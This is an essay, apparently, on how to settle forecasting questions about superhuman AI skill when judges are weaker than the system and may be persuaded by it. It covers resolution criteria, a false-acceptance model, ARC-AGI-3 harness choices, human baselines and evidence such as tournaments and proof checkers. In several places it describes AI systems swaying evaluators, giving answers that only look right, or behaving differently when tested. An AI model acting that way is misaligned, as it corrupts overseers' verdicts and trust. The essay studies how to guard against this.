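# Settling forecasts about superhuman AI skills when the system may persuade the judges

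## What makes a claim of superhuman skill hard to settle

A forecasting question asks about a future event precisely enough that someone can later declare the outcome. Forecasters answer with probabilities. On a prediction market, they do this by trading contracts that pay out if the answer is yes. On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform that is not a market, they state a probability directly and receive a score once the outcome is known. Artificial intelligence is one of Metaculus's main subjects, and an obvious question is when an AI system will be superhuman at some skill, such as diagnosis, mathematics or strategy. Someone must then decide whether this has happened, which is hard when the judges are worse at the skill than the system, and harder still when the system is good at persuading them.

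Resolution is the decision, made after the event or the deadline, on how a question came out. The resolver is the person, panel or mechanism that makes this decision by applying written conditions called the resolution criteria. The criteria often name a resolution source, a document or body whose statement will settle the question. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can resolve questions. They can answer yes or no, or decline to answer by marking a question "Ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened or "Annulled" if the facts are plain but the question didn't provide for them.

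Metaculus wants its questions to concern tangible facts that are "not a matter of opinion". Its example of a bad question is when the United States will collapse. The improved version is about the country's score in the Freedom in the World report for 2050. This is narrower, but people who otherwise disagree can look the score up. Metaculus also compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two forecasters read the criteria carefully and reach different but equally reasonable interpretations, one of them will probably score badly through no fault of their own. Their combined forecast will also mean little, because they were forecasting different events.

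Metaculus distinguishes two uses of a resolution source. Some questions are about what a named body declares, such as the electoral votes that the Electoral College records. Others are about the truth, and the source is only an acceptable approximation to it, as with a count of Covid deaths from the CDC, the American public health agency. Questions about superhuman skill are usually of the second kind, because people ask them to learn about the system and care about a panel's opinion only as a guide to that. It therefore helps to distinguish the verdict, which is what the resolver declares, from the fact, which is whether the system crossed the threshold.

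### A chess engine and a strategic adviser

Matches against the best human players can test the claim that a chess program is superhuman. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Some people disputed whether the match conditions had favoured the machine, and six games is a small sample. But people could know the score without understanding the moves, and the doubts faded as more results came in. In 2006 a program on an ordinary desktop computer beat Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, and there has been no major match of the kind since.

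Chess engines now mostly play each other. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reports ratings from one long-running group of testers. In its list for Fischer random chess, a variant that shuffles the starting position, an engine called Reckless is rated 4101 after 6,418 games and Stockfish 4093 after 5,897, each with an error margin of eight or nine points. Even a beginner who could not follow the games can see from these figures that the two engines are too close to separate. But the beginner cannot use the list to compare the engines with people, because its scale is not the one that FIDE, the international chess federation, uses for human players. That comparison requires playing humans against engines and counting the results.

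Suppose a system that is claimed to give superhuman strategic advice recommends that a company leave a market, and supplies four pages of reasons. The judge sees only the recommendation and the reasons. If the company follows the advice, the outcome becomes clear only some years later and is also affected by other events in those years. Nobody learns what would have happened if the company had stayed. To reliably tell excellent advice from merely plausible advice, the judge would already have to be a very good strategist.

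I think the difficulty of settling a claim of superhuman skill depends more on the evidence available than on whether the subject is tidy, like chess, or messy, like business. In chess, the rules determine the result of a game regardless of anyone's opinion. Without those results, a beginner shown a single proposed move and a paragraph arguing for it couldn't tell a deep sacrifice from a blunder, even though the skill behind the move would be the same.

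### Vagueness, weaker judges and influence

Three separate things make the advice claim hard, and a remedy for one of them leaves the others in place.

The word "superhuman" is vague. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, lists four things it could mean: better than the average person, better than the average expert, better than any individual, or better than the whole of humanity working together. A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) accepts that the top chess engines are superhuman, but finds the word unclear for games in which one side's gain need not be the other's loss. Much strategic advice concerns such situations. The word is also used loosely. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined claims that language systems had overtaken people on standard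 tests and found no real evidence for them in the systems of that time. The tests were so faulty that they couldn't show people were still ahead either.

Even a precisely worded claim is hard to settle when the judge is less able than the system. In Go, as Burden points out, the rules determine the winner, but a test of a system that finds breast cancer in mammograms needs experts to prepare the answers. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) notes that where experts cannot observe the truth directly, researchers commonly use human labels in place of ground truth, the answer that is correct regardless of anyone's opinion. If the labels are right 90% of the time, a system that is always right will agree with only 90% of them and appear to make mistakes, while a system that reproduces the labels, errors included, will score 100%. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*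 (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) makes the general point that humans would be "poor proxies for ground truth" for a superhuman model.

A weak judge may still be impartial, making mistakes that don't depend on who is being judged. If the system can influence the judge, the mistakes do depend on it, because it produces the evidence the judge sees. Burden observes that people overestimate the competence of systems that use fluent language, as they did with ELIZA, a very simple conversation program from the 1960s. He also warns that a system may behave differently when it is being tested. This can all happen without anyone intending it, because training that rewards answers people approve of will also reward some that only look right.

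These difficulties can cause errors in either direction. The resolver may declare that the system crossed the threshold when it did not (a false yes), or that it fell short when it actually crossed (a false no). A false no may happen because the judges could not follow a correct answer, or because the criteria demanded proof that nobody could collect. Metaculus acknowledges that a high burden of proof makes a question more likely to resolve no. A false yes could lead a company to hand its planning to a mediocre system, while a false no could lead a government to put off preparing for a capable one.

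### The verdict and the fact as probabilities

A small model keeps the two errors in view. Let p be the probability of the fact, that is, the probability that the system really has the skill. Let s be the true acceptance rate, how often judges accept a claim that is correct, and f the false acceptance rate, how often they accept a claim that is wrong. A yes can come about in two ways: the claim is correct and the judges accept it, or it is wrong and they accept it anyway. Adding the two gives the probability of a yes verdict:

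V = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Anyone who knows V, s and f can run the formula backwards to recover the fact:

p = (V − f)/(s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, to estimate how common a disease is from a test that sometimes errs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to large language models that grade other models' answers. In that paper, V is the share of answers that the grader marks correct. A forecasting question has only one verdict, so here V is the probability that forecasters assign to a yes verdict, but the arithmetic is the same.

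We assume that there is a 30% chance the system has the skill and that judges accept correct claims 90% of the time. Only f varies in the table.

| False acceptance rate f | Probability of a yes, V | Chance of the fact after a yes | Chance of the fact after a no | Chance that the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.34 | 79% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 39% | 10% | 45% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 30% | 30% | 66% |

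With f at 0.10, a yes comes from a correct claim with probability 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27 and from a wrong one with probability 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07. The total is 0.34, and 0.27 is 79% of that, so a yes raises belief in the skill from 30% to 79%. With f at 0.60, wrong claims contribute 0.42, more than correct ones do, and a yes raises belief only to 39%. With f at 0.90, the judges accept right and wrong claims equally often, so their verdict carries no information and belief stays at 30% either way. Lee and colleagues describe the limiting case, a grader that marks every answer correct and so reports a perfect score for any system.

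The last column is the resolution risk, the chance that a question's resolution doesn't match the fact it was meant to track. Judges who try to lower this risk by being more suspicious of every claim may also reject more correct ones. If they accept only 45% of correct claims, with f still at 0.10, then after a verdict of "no" there is a 21% chance that the system has the skill, up from 5%.

### What persuasion does to the price

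In this model, persuasion is anything that raises f. Ignoring interest and traders' attitudes to risk, a contract that pays one dollar on a yes verdict has a fair price of V dollars. If f rises from 0.10 to 0.60, the price rises from 34 cents to 69 cents, even though the system is no more skilled. A trader who bought before the rise has made money by correctly predicting the judges' behavior.

The price also becomes less sensitive to skill as f rises. A rise of ten percentage points in p adds eight cents to the price when f is 0.10, three cents when f is 0.60, and nothing when f is 0.90. In that last market, a trader would waste time studying the system and would do better to study the panel, because the price now forecasts the panel's verdict. That would be fine if the question had asked what the panel would declare, but readers will take the price as a statement about the system.

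Anyone who infers the chance of real skill from the market price can be badly wrong if they use the wrong false acceptance rate, f. Someone who sees a price of 69 cents and believes that f is still 0.10 will compute (0.69 − 0.10)/0.80 and conclude that the chance is about 74%, when it is 30%. The opposite mistake is easier to notice. Someone who sees 34 cents and assumes that f is 0.60 will get a negative probability. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) calls such a result meaningless and explains that it occurs when the yes rate is lower than the false acceptance rate. A negative result shows that an input is wrong, but not which one.

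Even with sound judges, the probability that a claim is accepted rarely equals the probability that it is true. Lee and colleagues give the example of a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. Its raw score is too high when the true share of correct answers is below 75% and too low when it is above. In forecasting, imperfect judges would likewise inflate the forecast probability of unlikely achievements in particular, because there are more wrong claims for them to accept.

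### When the error rates are unknown or unstable

The model assumes that s and f are known and stable, and that s exceeds f. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states the last condition as the judge doing better than random guessing. The correction divides by s − f, known as Youden's J, so a one-point error in V becomes a 1.25-point error in p if J is 0.80, and an error of more than three points if J is 0.30.

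Stability is harder to assume. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the same AI judge grade two models on biology questions with known answers. The judge's J was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's, so it could separate right from wrong answers fairly well for the first model but barely for the second. On mathematics questions the gap was smaller and might have been chance. On the biology questions, using shared error rates for the two models produced a confident estimate that ranked the better model lower. These were automatic judges, and neither model was trying to persuade them. There is more reason to expect f to shift when a persuasive system faces human judges, because persuasion works by shifting it.

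Researchers who use the correction sometimes have to assume, without testing, that s and f are stable. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured an s of 0.87 and an f of 0.03 for an automatic judge of whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. It measured these values on cases built around AI reviews but also applied them to comparisons between human reviewers, an extension it describes as plausible but untested.

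The rates s and f have to be extrapolated further when the skill is superhuman. Organisers can measure them only on claims whose correct answers they know, and must then assume that the same rates hold for claims that nobody can check. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by defining human evaluation as the ground truth that the automatic grader is meant to match. Organisers can't use that definition once the system is better than the humans.

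## Writing the threshold: superhuman compared with whom, and under what conditions

In the arithmetic above, p is the chance that a system has crossed a threshold. The question writer sets that threshold by choosing which humans the system must beat, at which tasks, under what conditions and by how much. Two questions about "superhuman" skill can set such different thresholds that one resolves yes years before the other.

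### The humans to beat

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes performance levels for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, but the levels also apply to single skills. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and an "exceptional" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The percentiles cover only adults who have the relevant skill, so those for writing English cover only adults who are literate and fluent in it. The paper rates Deep Blue as exceptional, although it had beaten the world chess champion, and the later engine Stockfish as superhuman. These ratings are approximate, but a forecaster in 1996 would have wanted to know whether beating the champion counted as superhuman.

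Other definitions use different comparisons. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares the system with a well-educated adult. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) grades systems in levels up to superintelligence, and at the top level it compares them with groups of experts or the best existing automated systems.

The right comparison group depends on what readers will do with the answer. A company considering replacing its strategy consultants should compare the system with those consultants. A government that fears a system could out-plan its own staff needs a comparison with a good team. Ordinary adults are the easiest to recruit, but a system that beats them at strategy may still be worse than any professional.

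The more demanding comparisons are also harder to test. Suppose a system beats all n people whom the organisers drew at random from the comparison class. If a share q of the class could beat it, the chance that the sample included none of them is (1 − q)ⁿ. Beating ten people therefore shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of the class could win. Showing that fewer than 1% could win takes about 300 people, and the system must beat every one. No random sample can show that the share is zero. To support a claim that the system beats everyone, the organisers must test it against the best people. Ratings and championships make those people easy to find in chess, but nobody keeps such a ranking of strategists.

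### The range of tasks

For a general system, the writer must also say which tasks count. Morris and colleagues include most non-physical tasks, among them learning new skills, but decline to say what share a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people are also better at some tasks than others. Showing that a system reaches a level requires a broad survey of tasks, but on their account, showing that it falls short only takes some tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

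"Levels of AGI" proposes that any test of AGI be a "living benchmark", to which people keep adding tasks. New tasks keep the test relevant, but they can also move the threshold after people have made their forecasts. A question writer can limit this problem by specifying one version of the test, or by stating in advance who may add tasks and until when.

The paper sorts systems only into narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this two-way split in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality instead. A question about "strategy" raises the same problem on a smaller scale. A system might be excellent at pricing and poor at negotiation, so the question has to list the tasks.

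### The same model with two scores

Test conditions can decide whether an AI system counts as superhuman even when everyone agrees on the tasks and on which humans to compare it with. The clearest recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small turn-based games without instructions, so a player must work out both the rules and the goal. For each level of a game, the ARC Prize Foundation divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the AI system took, and squares the result (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, it scores 1% for that level. The best AI systems scored below 1% overall when the test came out in March 2026.

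In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on the same games with two harnesses and published both scores on the same day. A harness is the software around a model in a test, which sets its tools, memory and number of attempts. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for the model to preserve its hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations. A question asking whether any AI system would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026 could reasonably have been resolved as either yes or no.

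The amount of reasoning the testers allowed also mattered, but only on the Standard harness, where Astra's score ranged from 17.5% at the "low" setting to 62.7% at the maximum. On the Provider Adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it allows a like-for-like comparison of models from different companies, and that a future AGI should be able to manage with it. But people remember what they were thinking a moment ago without special software, so the Provider Adapter arguably gives the model something the human players always had. The Standard harness seems the better choice for deciding which company's model is best, but it would be odd to ignore the 99.9% when the question is what a system can do.

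The case for excluding harnesses that people write for particular games is stronger. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with a handcrafted one, but on another game it scored 0% either way. Much of the success on the first game was due to the people who wrote the harness.

The criteria need to name the harness, the version of the test and the scoring rule, not just the leaderboard, because a leaderboard's reporting rules can change. In April 2026 the foundation wrote that its official leaderboard would use no harness. After testing Astra, it announced that it would report the Standard and Provider Adapter results side by side. A question that relied on "the official leaderboard" would have become ambiguous.

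### Time, tools, cost and length

ARC-AGI-3 compares people and AI systems only by the number of moves they make in the game, and does not count reasoning between moves. If the writer required equal cost instead, the verdict would change again, and the humans would be far ahead. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that set, while the foundation paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

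The comparison also depends on which tools the humans may use. Morris and colleagues leave this open, but note that a self-driving car's safety should probably be compared with that of a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a setup that let it write and run its own programs, and warned readers that the human players had no scratch pad or code interpreter. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

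A threshold for strategic advice would have to specify whether the human consultant gets a day or a month, has research staff, and may write as many pages as the system. A length limit is especially useful when judges will read the answers, because four pages of reasons may impress them more than one page, even if the advice is no better.

### Average and worst-case performance

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It is clearly ahead under a rule based on averages. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* sets a much stricter rule, requiring a superhuman system to outperform the human player in at least one game and never be outperformed in any. If we treat each level as a game, Astra would fail if the human did better on even one of the remaining 4%.

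Burden imagines a chess system that beats the world champion but loses to an amateur, and asks whether it is good at chess. The answer depends on what the system is used for. Average performance is a suitable measure for work in which mistakes are frequent and do little harm. A company that will follow a system's advice once, on whether to leave a market, should care more about how bad the system's worst advice is.

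A worst-case rule is hard to apply because nobody can test every case, and a longer test gives even an excellent system more chances to fail. A workable compromise is to require a high average score and list the specific failures that would disqualify the system.

### How good is the human baseline?

A claim that an AI outperforms humans is only as reliable as the measurement of human performance. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes an unusually large effort, which tested 458 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, but only about ten people, or a few more, played each game. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two players solved each one. In the 25 games whose results are public, players solved the whole game in only 145 of 342 attempts (42%).

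The efficiency baseline has a different problem, because it is the median number of actions among players who completed a level and so excludes those who got stuck. In one public game, only two of twelve players completed the last level, so its baseline is based on those two. Even with ten successful players, a 98% confidence interval for the median in the wider population would run from the second-best player to the second-worst. Much of this noise averages out over many games, so the overall comparison is more reliable than one on any single level.

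The foundation also changed the baseline after previewing the test. At first it used the second-best player on each level, but in at least one case an unlucky early choice could make that player's action count impossible to match. It switched to the median player and raised the maximum score for a level. The foundation put the overall effect at about half a percentage point, but such a change could matter much more for a system close to human performance. If the second-best player took 10 actions and the median player took 15, a system that also took 15 would score 44% under the old baseline and 100% under the new one.

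Incentives can make humans look worse than they are. The players received about $130 for 90 minutes and another $5 for each game they solved, but nothing for using fewer actions, which is what the score measures. Players with a reason to use fewer actions might have set a tougher baseline. The foundation was more careful with its instructions, giving people and AI systems the same prompt and telling neither that this was an ARC test. Otherwise, a system told to use fewer actions could beat people who thought they only had to finish.

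### The size of the lead and the number of attempts

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* has a statistical rule for deciding when a lead over the experts is real. For a family of n related tasks, it takes the system's average quality q_A and the experts' average quality q_H and computes a margin:

m = (q_A − q_H) / (d/√n)

d is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences between the system and the experts, so d/√n is the standard error of the average difference. The system passes if m reaches a set value, such as 2, which corresponds to about 95% confidence.

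If d is 10 points and there are 25 tasks, the standard error is 2 points and the system needs a lead of 4. With 2,500 tasks, a lead of 0.4 points is enough. A long test can therefore certify a lead too small to matter, so a sensible criterion also sets a minimum lead. The margin would not reveal that the organisers had happened to recruit weak experts, because weak experts increase the system's lead on every task but may hardly change d.

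The scale's highest level requires a statistically significant lead in every family of tasks, which is hard to show even for a system that truly leads in all of them. Suppose there are ten independent families and the system's true lead in each is three standard errors. It has an 84% chance of showing a significant lead in any one family, but only an 18% chance of doing so in all ten.

Allowing repeated attempts raises a system's measured success rate. A system that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries. This is an advantage if someone can recognise the correct attempt, as with a program that either runs or crashes. With strategic advice, the judges may be unable to tell which of the ten answers is good, so a criterion that counts the best one would credit the system with a success nobody could use.

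Testing many systems has a similar effect. A system that is exactly as good as the experts has about a 2% chance of reaching m = 2 by luck. If thirty such systems take the test independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. A question about the *first* superhuman system should therefore require any system that passes to repeat its result on fresh tasks.

### Doing it and being able to do it

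Suppose that in 2000 a forecaster predicted that by 2020 a program would be superhuman at the board game Othello after learning only by playing against itself. AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi this way, and the same design would very plausibly work for Othello. But if nobody built the Othello version, the question would resolve no, and the forecaster would lose points despite having been right about the technology.

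If there is a 90% chance that a skill is feasible by the deadline, and a 40% chance that someone will then build and test the system, a careful forecaster should give a 36% chance that the skill will be demonstrated by then. A reader who takes 36% as the chance that the skill is feasible will badly underestimate what AI can do. Readers can make the same mistake when researchers lose interest in a test and stop running new systems on it.

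The alternative is to ask whether someone who had tried with the technology of 2020 and a stated budget would almost certainly have succeeded. Morris and colleagues favour this approach for AGI. They want to define it by what a system could do, because a company may hold back a capable system for legal or ethical reasons. But they still expect the system to demonstrate the tasks. If no such system exists, someone has to judge whether one could have been built. That brings back the judges' error rates, s and f, which a record of Othello games would have avoided.

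### Two Metaculus questions on general AI

Metaculus's long-running questions on general AI show how these choices age. One of them opened in January 2020. In its original form, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, it required a single system to pass four tests, all of them supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person:

- a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the system from a human, of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize
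- at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to
- a mathematics score at the 75th percentile on the SAT, the American college admission exam
- learning the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play

Metaculus has since renamed the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), removing AGI from the title. The original text also allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. The later wording drops this limit, which would be hard to check for a model trained on much of the internet. The Loebner criteria were loose enough that the site's administrators had to publish an interpretation of them. According to Blockchain News, a news aggregator, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick pointed out in February 2026 that leading models had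 already met several of the tests.

Yet the question was still open in July 2026. The forecasters' estimated date had moved later, from October 2027 in a copy from October 2025 to August 2028 on Metaculus's own list in July 2026, even though AI systems improved a great deal in those nine months. One plausible explanation is the Othello problem, since few laboratories have a reason to test a single system on both an old chatbot contest and an old Atari game.

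A harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, opened in August 2020. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* records its wording from March 2026. The tests need only be possible for "at least some humans". They include a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges actively try to expose the machine, and 90% average accuracy on a broad set of exam questions. The system must also be able to assemble a detailed model car. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, do not require physical skills for AGI. A system that could out-think every scientist but not assemble the car might qualify as superintelligent on their scale without resolving this question. In July 2026, the forecasters' estimate was October 2032.

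Neither question is about superhuman skill as such, though readers may easily mistake the dates for forecasts of it. Published definitions differ on nearly every choice.

| Definition | Whom the system is compared with | What it must do | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, superhuman level | All humans | Outperform them at one task, or at most non-physical tasks for a general system | Demonstrated ability, without deployment |
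| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, top level | Groups of experts, or the best automated systems | Lead significantly in every family of tasks | Test results under identical constraints |
| *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* | A representative human player | Win at some games, lose at none, and never play below average | Results, plus expert opinion on the play |
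| Metaculus, "weakly general" (original text) | A typical college-educated person | Pass four fixed tests | A demonstration, or a credible statement by the developers |
| Metaculus's "first general" question | At least some humans | Pass fixed tests, including a physical one | A single demonstration is enough for the Turing and assembly tests |

### Precise criteria and faithful ones

The Metaculus tests are fairly precise, but a company could train one network on all four of the "weakly general" tests and satisfy the wording without building anything general. Some forecasters suspect that Metaculus's harder question, about strong AGI, has the same weakness. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a question on the play-money trading site Manifold, will resolve no if its creator feels comfortable calling whatever system settles the Metaculus question AGI. In April 2026 traders put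 the chance that the criteria are too weak at 76%, but only seven people had traded, so the number means little. The Manifold question directly addresses whether a system is AGI, which the Metaculus tests may fail to measure, but it depends on one person's feeling rather than on tests that many people can check.

ARC Prize faced the same difficulty with its own test. It did not claim that Astra is AGI even after Astra's 99.9% score, and it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

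A precise test can miss part of the skill, while a faithful criterion asks a panel to judge all of it. Which is better depends partly on how easily the system can sway the panel. Suppose again that there is a 30% chance the system has the skill, and that a precise test passes 60% of systems that have it, since some never take the test, and 20% of those that don't. The resolution risk is then 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.20, or 26%. The judges in the earlier table had a risk of only 10% when they accepted one wrong claim in ten, so the faithful criterion is better with a panel like that. But if persuasion raises the panel's false acceptance rate above about 33%, the precise test has the lower risk.

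## Choosing evidence that does not depend on being convinced

If persuasion makes a panel accept too many wrong claims, the question writer can give the panel an easier job, such as reading a score instead of weighing an argument. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discusses the same difficulty with human experts. He asks how a novice can reasonably trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other while remaining a novice. He traces the problem to Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

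### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things a novice might go by:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

An expert's arguments are the most obvious evidence, but they are also the hardest for a novice to use. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice has no way of knowing whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can find out, now or later. Many premises in an expert's argument are esoteric. The novice is also poorly placed to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion, so the argument can rarely justify belief on its merits.

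A novice can still watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every point and the other never does, Goldman thinks this is some evidence, though not conclusive, that the first knows more. He puts less weight on quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more. Training an AI system on human approval can similarly teach it to give such replies without knowing more.

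A persuasive system writes its own arguments, so it has complete control over them as evidence. It has less control over whether others agree, but their agreement counts for less when they don't judge independently. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose an independent expert endorses 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. One endorsement then doubles the odds that a claim is true, and ten independent endorsements multiply them by 1,024. If nine of the experts copy the first, the ten endorsements together only double the odds. Ten AI models trained on much the same text may be closer to the guru's followers than to ten independent experts, and so may ten people who have all read the system's four pages of reasons.

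Credentials help a novice judge only if the people who awarded them had a better way of judging than the novice has. A judge who knows that a company profits from a favourable verdict has reason to discount its claims, but can't work out by how much from that alone.

A system has less control over its track record of predictions than over any other evidence. Someone who knows no astronomy can see whether an eclipse arrives when an astronomer said it would, and no later argument can change the result. But a developer can choose which predictions to show, and a novice may not realise that some were as easy as predicting a sunrise. The record therefore needs to include every prediction and appear beside a human record on the same questions.

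### Ranking the evidence

The same reasoning applies to tests of an AI system. The table ranks six kinds of evidence by how little the system's arguments can affect a verdict based on them.

| Evidence | What the judge must do | Where argument can enter |
|---|---|---|
| A contest with a winner | Read the score | Whether the conditions were fair |
| An outcome in the world | See what happened | Whether skill or luck produced it |
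| A machine-checked result | Run the checker and confirm that the formal statement is the intended one | What the formal statement means |
| A hidden answer key | Compare each answer with the key | Whether the key is right, and whether a differently worded answer matches it |
| Graders with a marking scheme | Decide which marks the work has earned | Any mark that needs interpretation |
| An overall impression | Decide how good the work seems | Everywhere |

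The order of the top three is approximate. A formal theorem is harder to confirm than rain, but easier to confirm than a claim that a company's profits were due to its adviser. A hidden answer key is usually no better than the experts who wrote it, unless the answers come from another source, such as an experiment with unpublished results. Marking schemes limit what graders can reward, but the graders still have to follow the work, as mathematicians did when they marked AI systems' solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

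Strategic advice usually gets the evidence in the bottom row. Organisers could move it up by randomly assigning several thousand small shops to receive advice from either the system or a human consultant, then comparing the shops' profits a year later. Suppose profit growth varies between shops with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the system's advice raises growth by 2 points more than the consultant's. The organisers would need about 1,570 shops in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. They would learn something about the system's advice to small shops, but perhaps not much about its advice on whether a multinational should leave a market. Persuasion could also affect the result, since shopkeepers might follow the system's advice more faithfully than the consultant's. The shops would benefit from this, but the higher profits would not show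 that the system's strategy was better.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting is one of the few intellectual skills that can be checked against large numbers of real outcomes. Tournament entrants give probabilities, and a formula scores them against what happens. A bot's explanation of its forecast doesn't affect its score. The explanation may matter more elsewhere, since Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* observes that explicit reasoning is useful for persuading decision-makers to take a bot's forecasts seriously.

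Outcomes are poor evidence if the forecaster can look them up. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, announced a bot that it called a superhuman forecaster. It had tested the bot on questions whose outcomes were already known, and critics objected that information about those outcomes could have reached the bot. Live questions avoid this problem because nobody knows the answers yet, so they can't be in a model's training data. Metaculus (2026) gives this as a reason for trusting FutureEval, its continuing comparison of AI systems with people.

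On live questions, the bots of 2025 were clearly behind professional forecasters. In the second quarter of that year, Metaculus found that the bots had an average head-to-head score of −20.03 against the professionals, with an interval from −28.63 to −11.41. This score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two sides gave to what actually happened, so −20 means that the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The whole interval is below zero, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

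In February 2026 the professionals were still ahead, and Metaculus projected that AI systems could pass them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means the two were statistically indistinguishable. That is weaker than showing they were equal. With an interval as wide as in 2025, about 8.6 points on either side, the comparison would usually have missed a real human lead of five points.

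On 5 September an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Telling the Future, whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, had already described results from such cups as closer to exhibition matches than to stringent head-to-head contests. A bot's win may partly reflect how many bots entered. If half the entrants were bots exactly as good as the humans, a bot would win half the time, and bots would take at least three of the top five places half the time. The human entrants also had only $5,000 in prize money to share, so the best human forecasters may have spent their time on other things.

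People have more reason to try hard on prediction markets, where they can make money. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the exchange Kalshi, the sixth-best return in its history. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a similar figure from a startup founder as credible. But people noticed this record because it was extreme, and luck could explain it. The money grew about 55,000-fold, or nearly sixteen doublings. If 100,000 people kept staking everything on fair coin tosses, we would expect one or two of them to win sixteen in a row. Another company, FutureSearch, gained 6% on a $100,000 portfolio between June and September, which a few lucky bets could also explain. Evidence from trading would be stronger if the companies had named their accounts in advance and published every trade.

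The July result showed only parity with the best human forecasters, so a question that required a clear AI lead could not have resolved yes on it. A question on whether an AI would win a Metaculus Cup would have resolved yes in September. By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* described AI forecasters as equal to or better than the best humans on traditional questions.

The remaining doubts are about conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if we do something. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary forecasts, and the experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought the systems were still behind the top human forecasters. Conditional forecasts are also harder to check against outcomes. If the condition never comes true, nobody can score the forecast, and if it does, nobody sees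 what would have happened otherwise, as with the advice to leave a market. Even a long series of tournament wins would therefore leave much of strategic skill untested.

### What a proof checker settles

Mathematicians have traditionally accepted a proof once experts have read it and agreed that it is sound, but a well-written proof with a subtle gap may get past them. Lean, a programming language for writing out proofs, lets a computer check every step. Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe its design in *Lean* as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel is a short program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or how convincing the accompanying text is.

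The kernel may have faults too, and Lean has had at least one bug that could let a false proof through. Programmers have therefore written versions of the kernel in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

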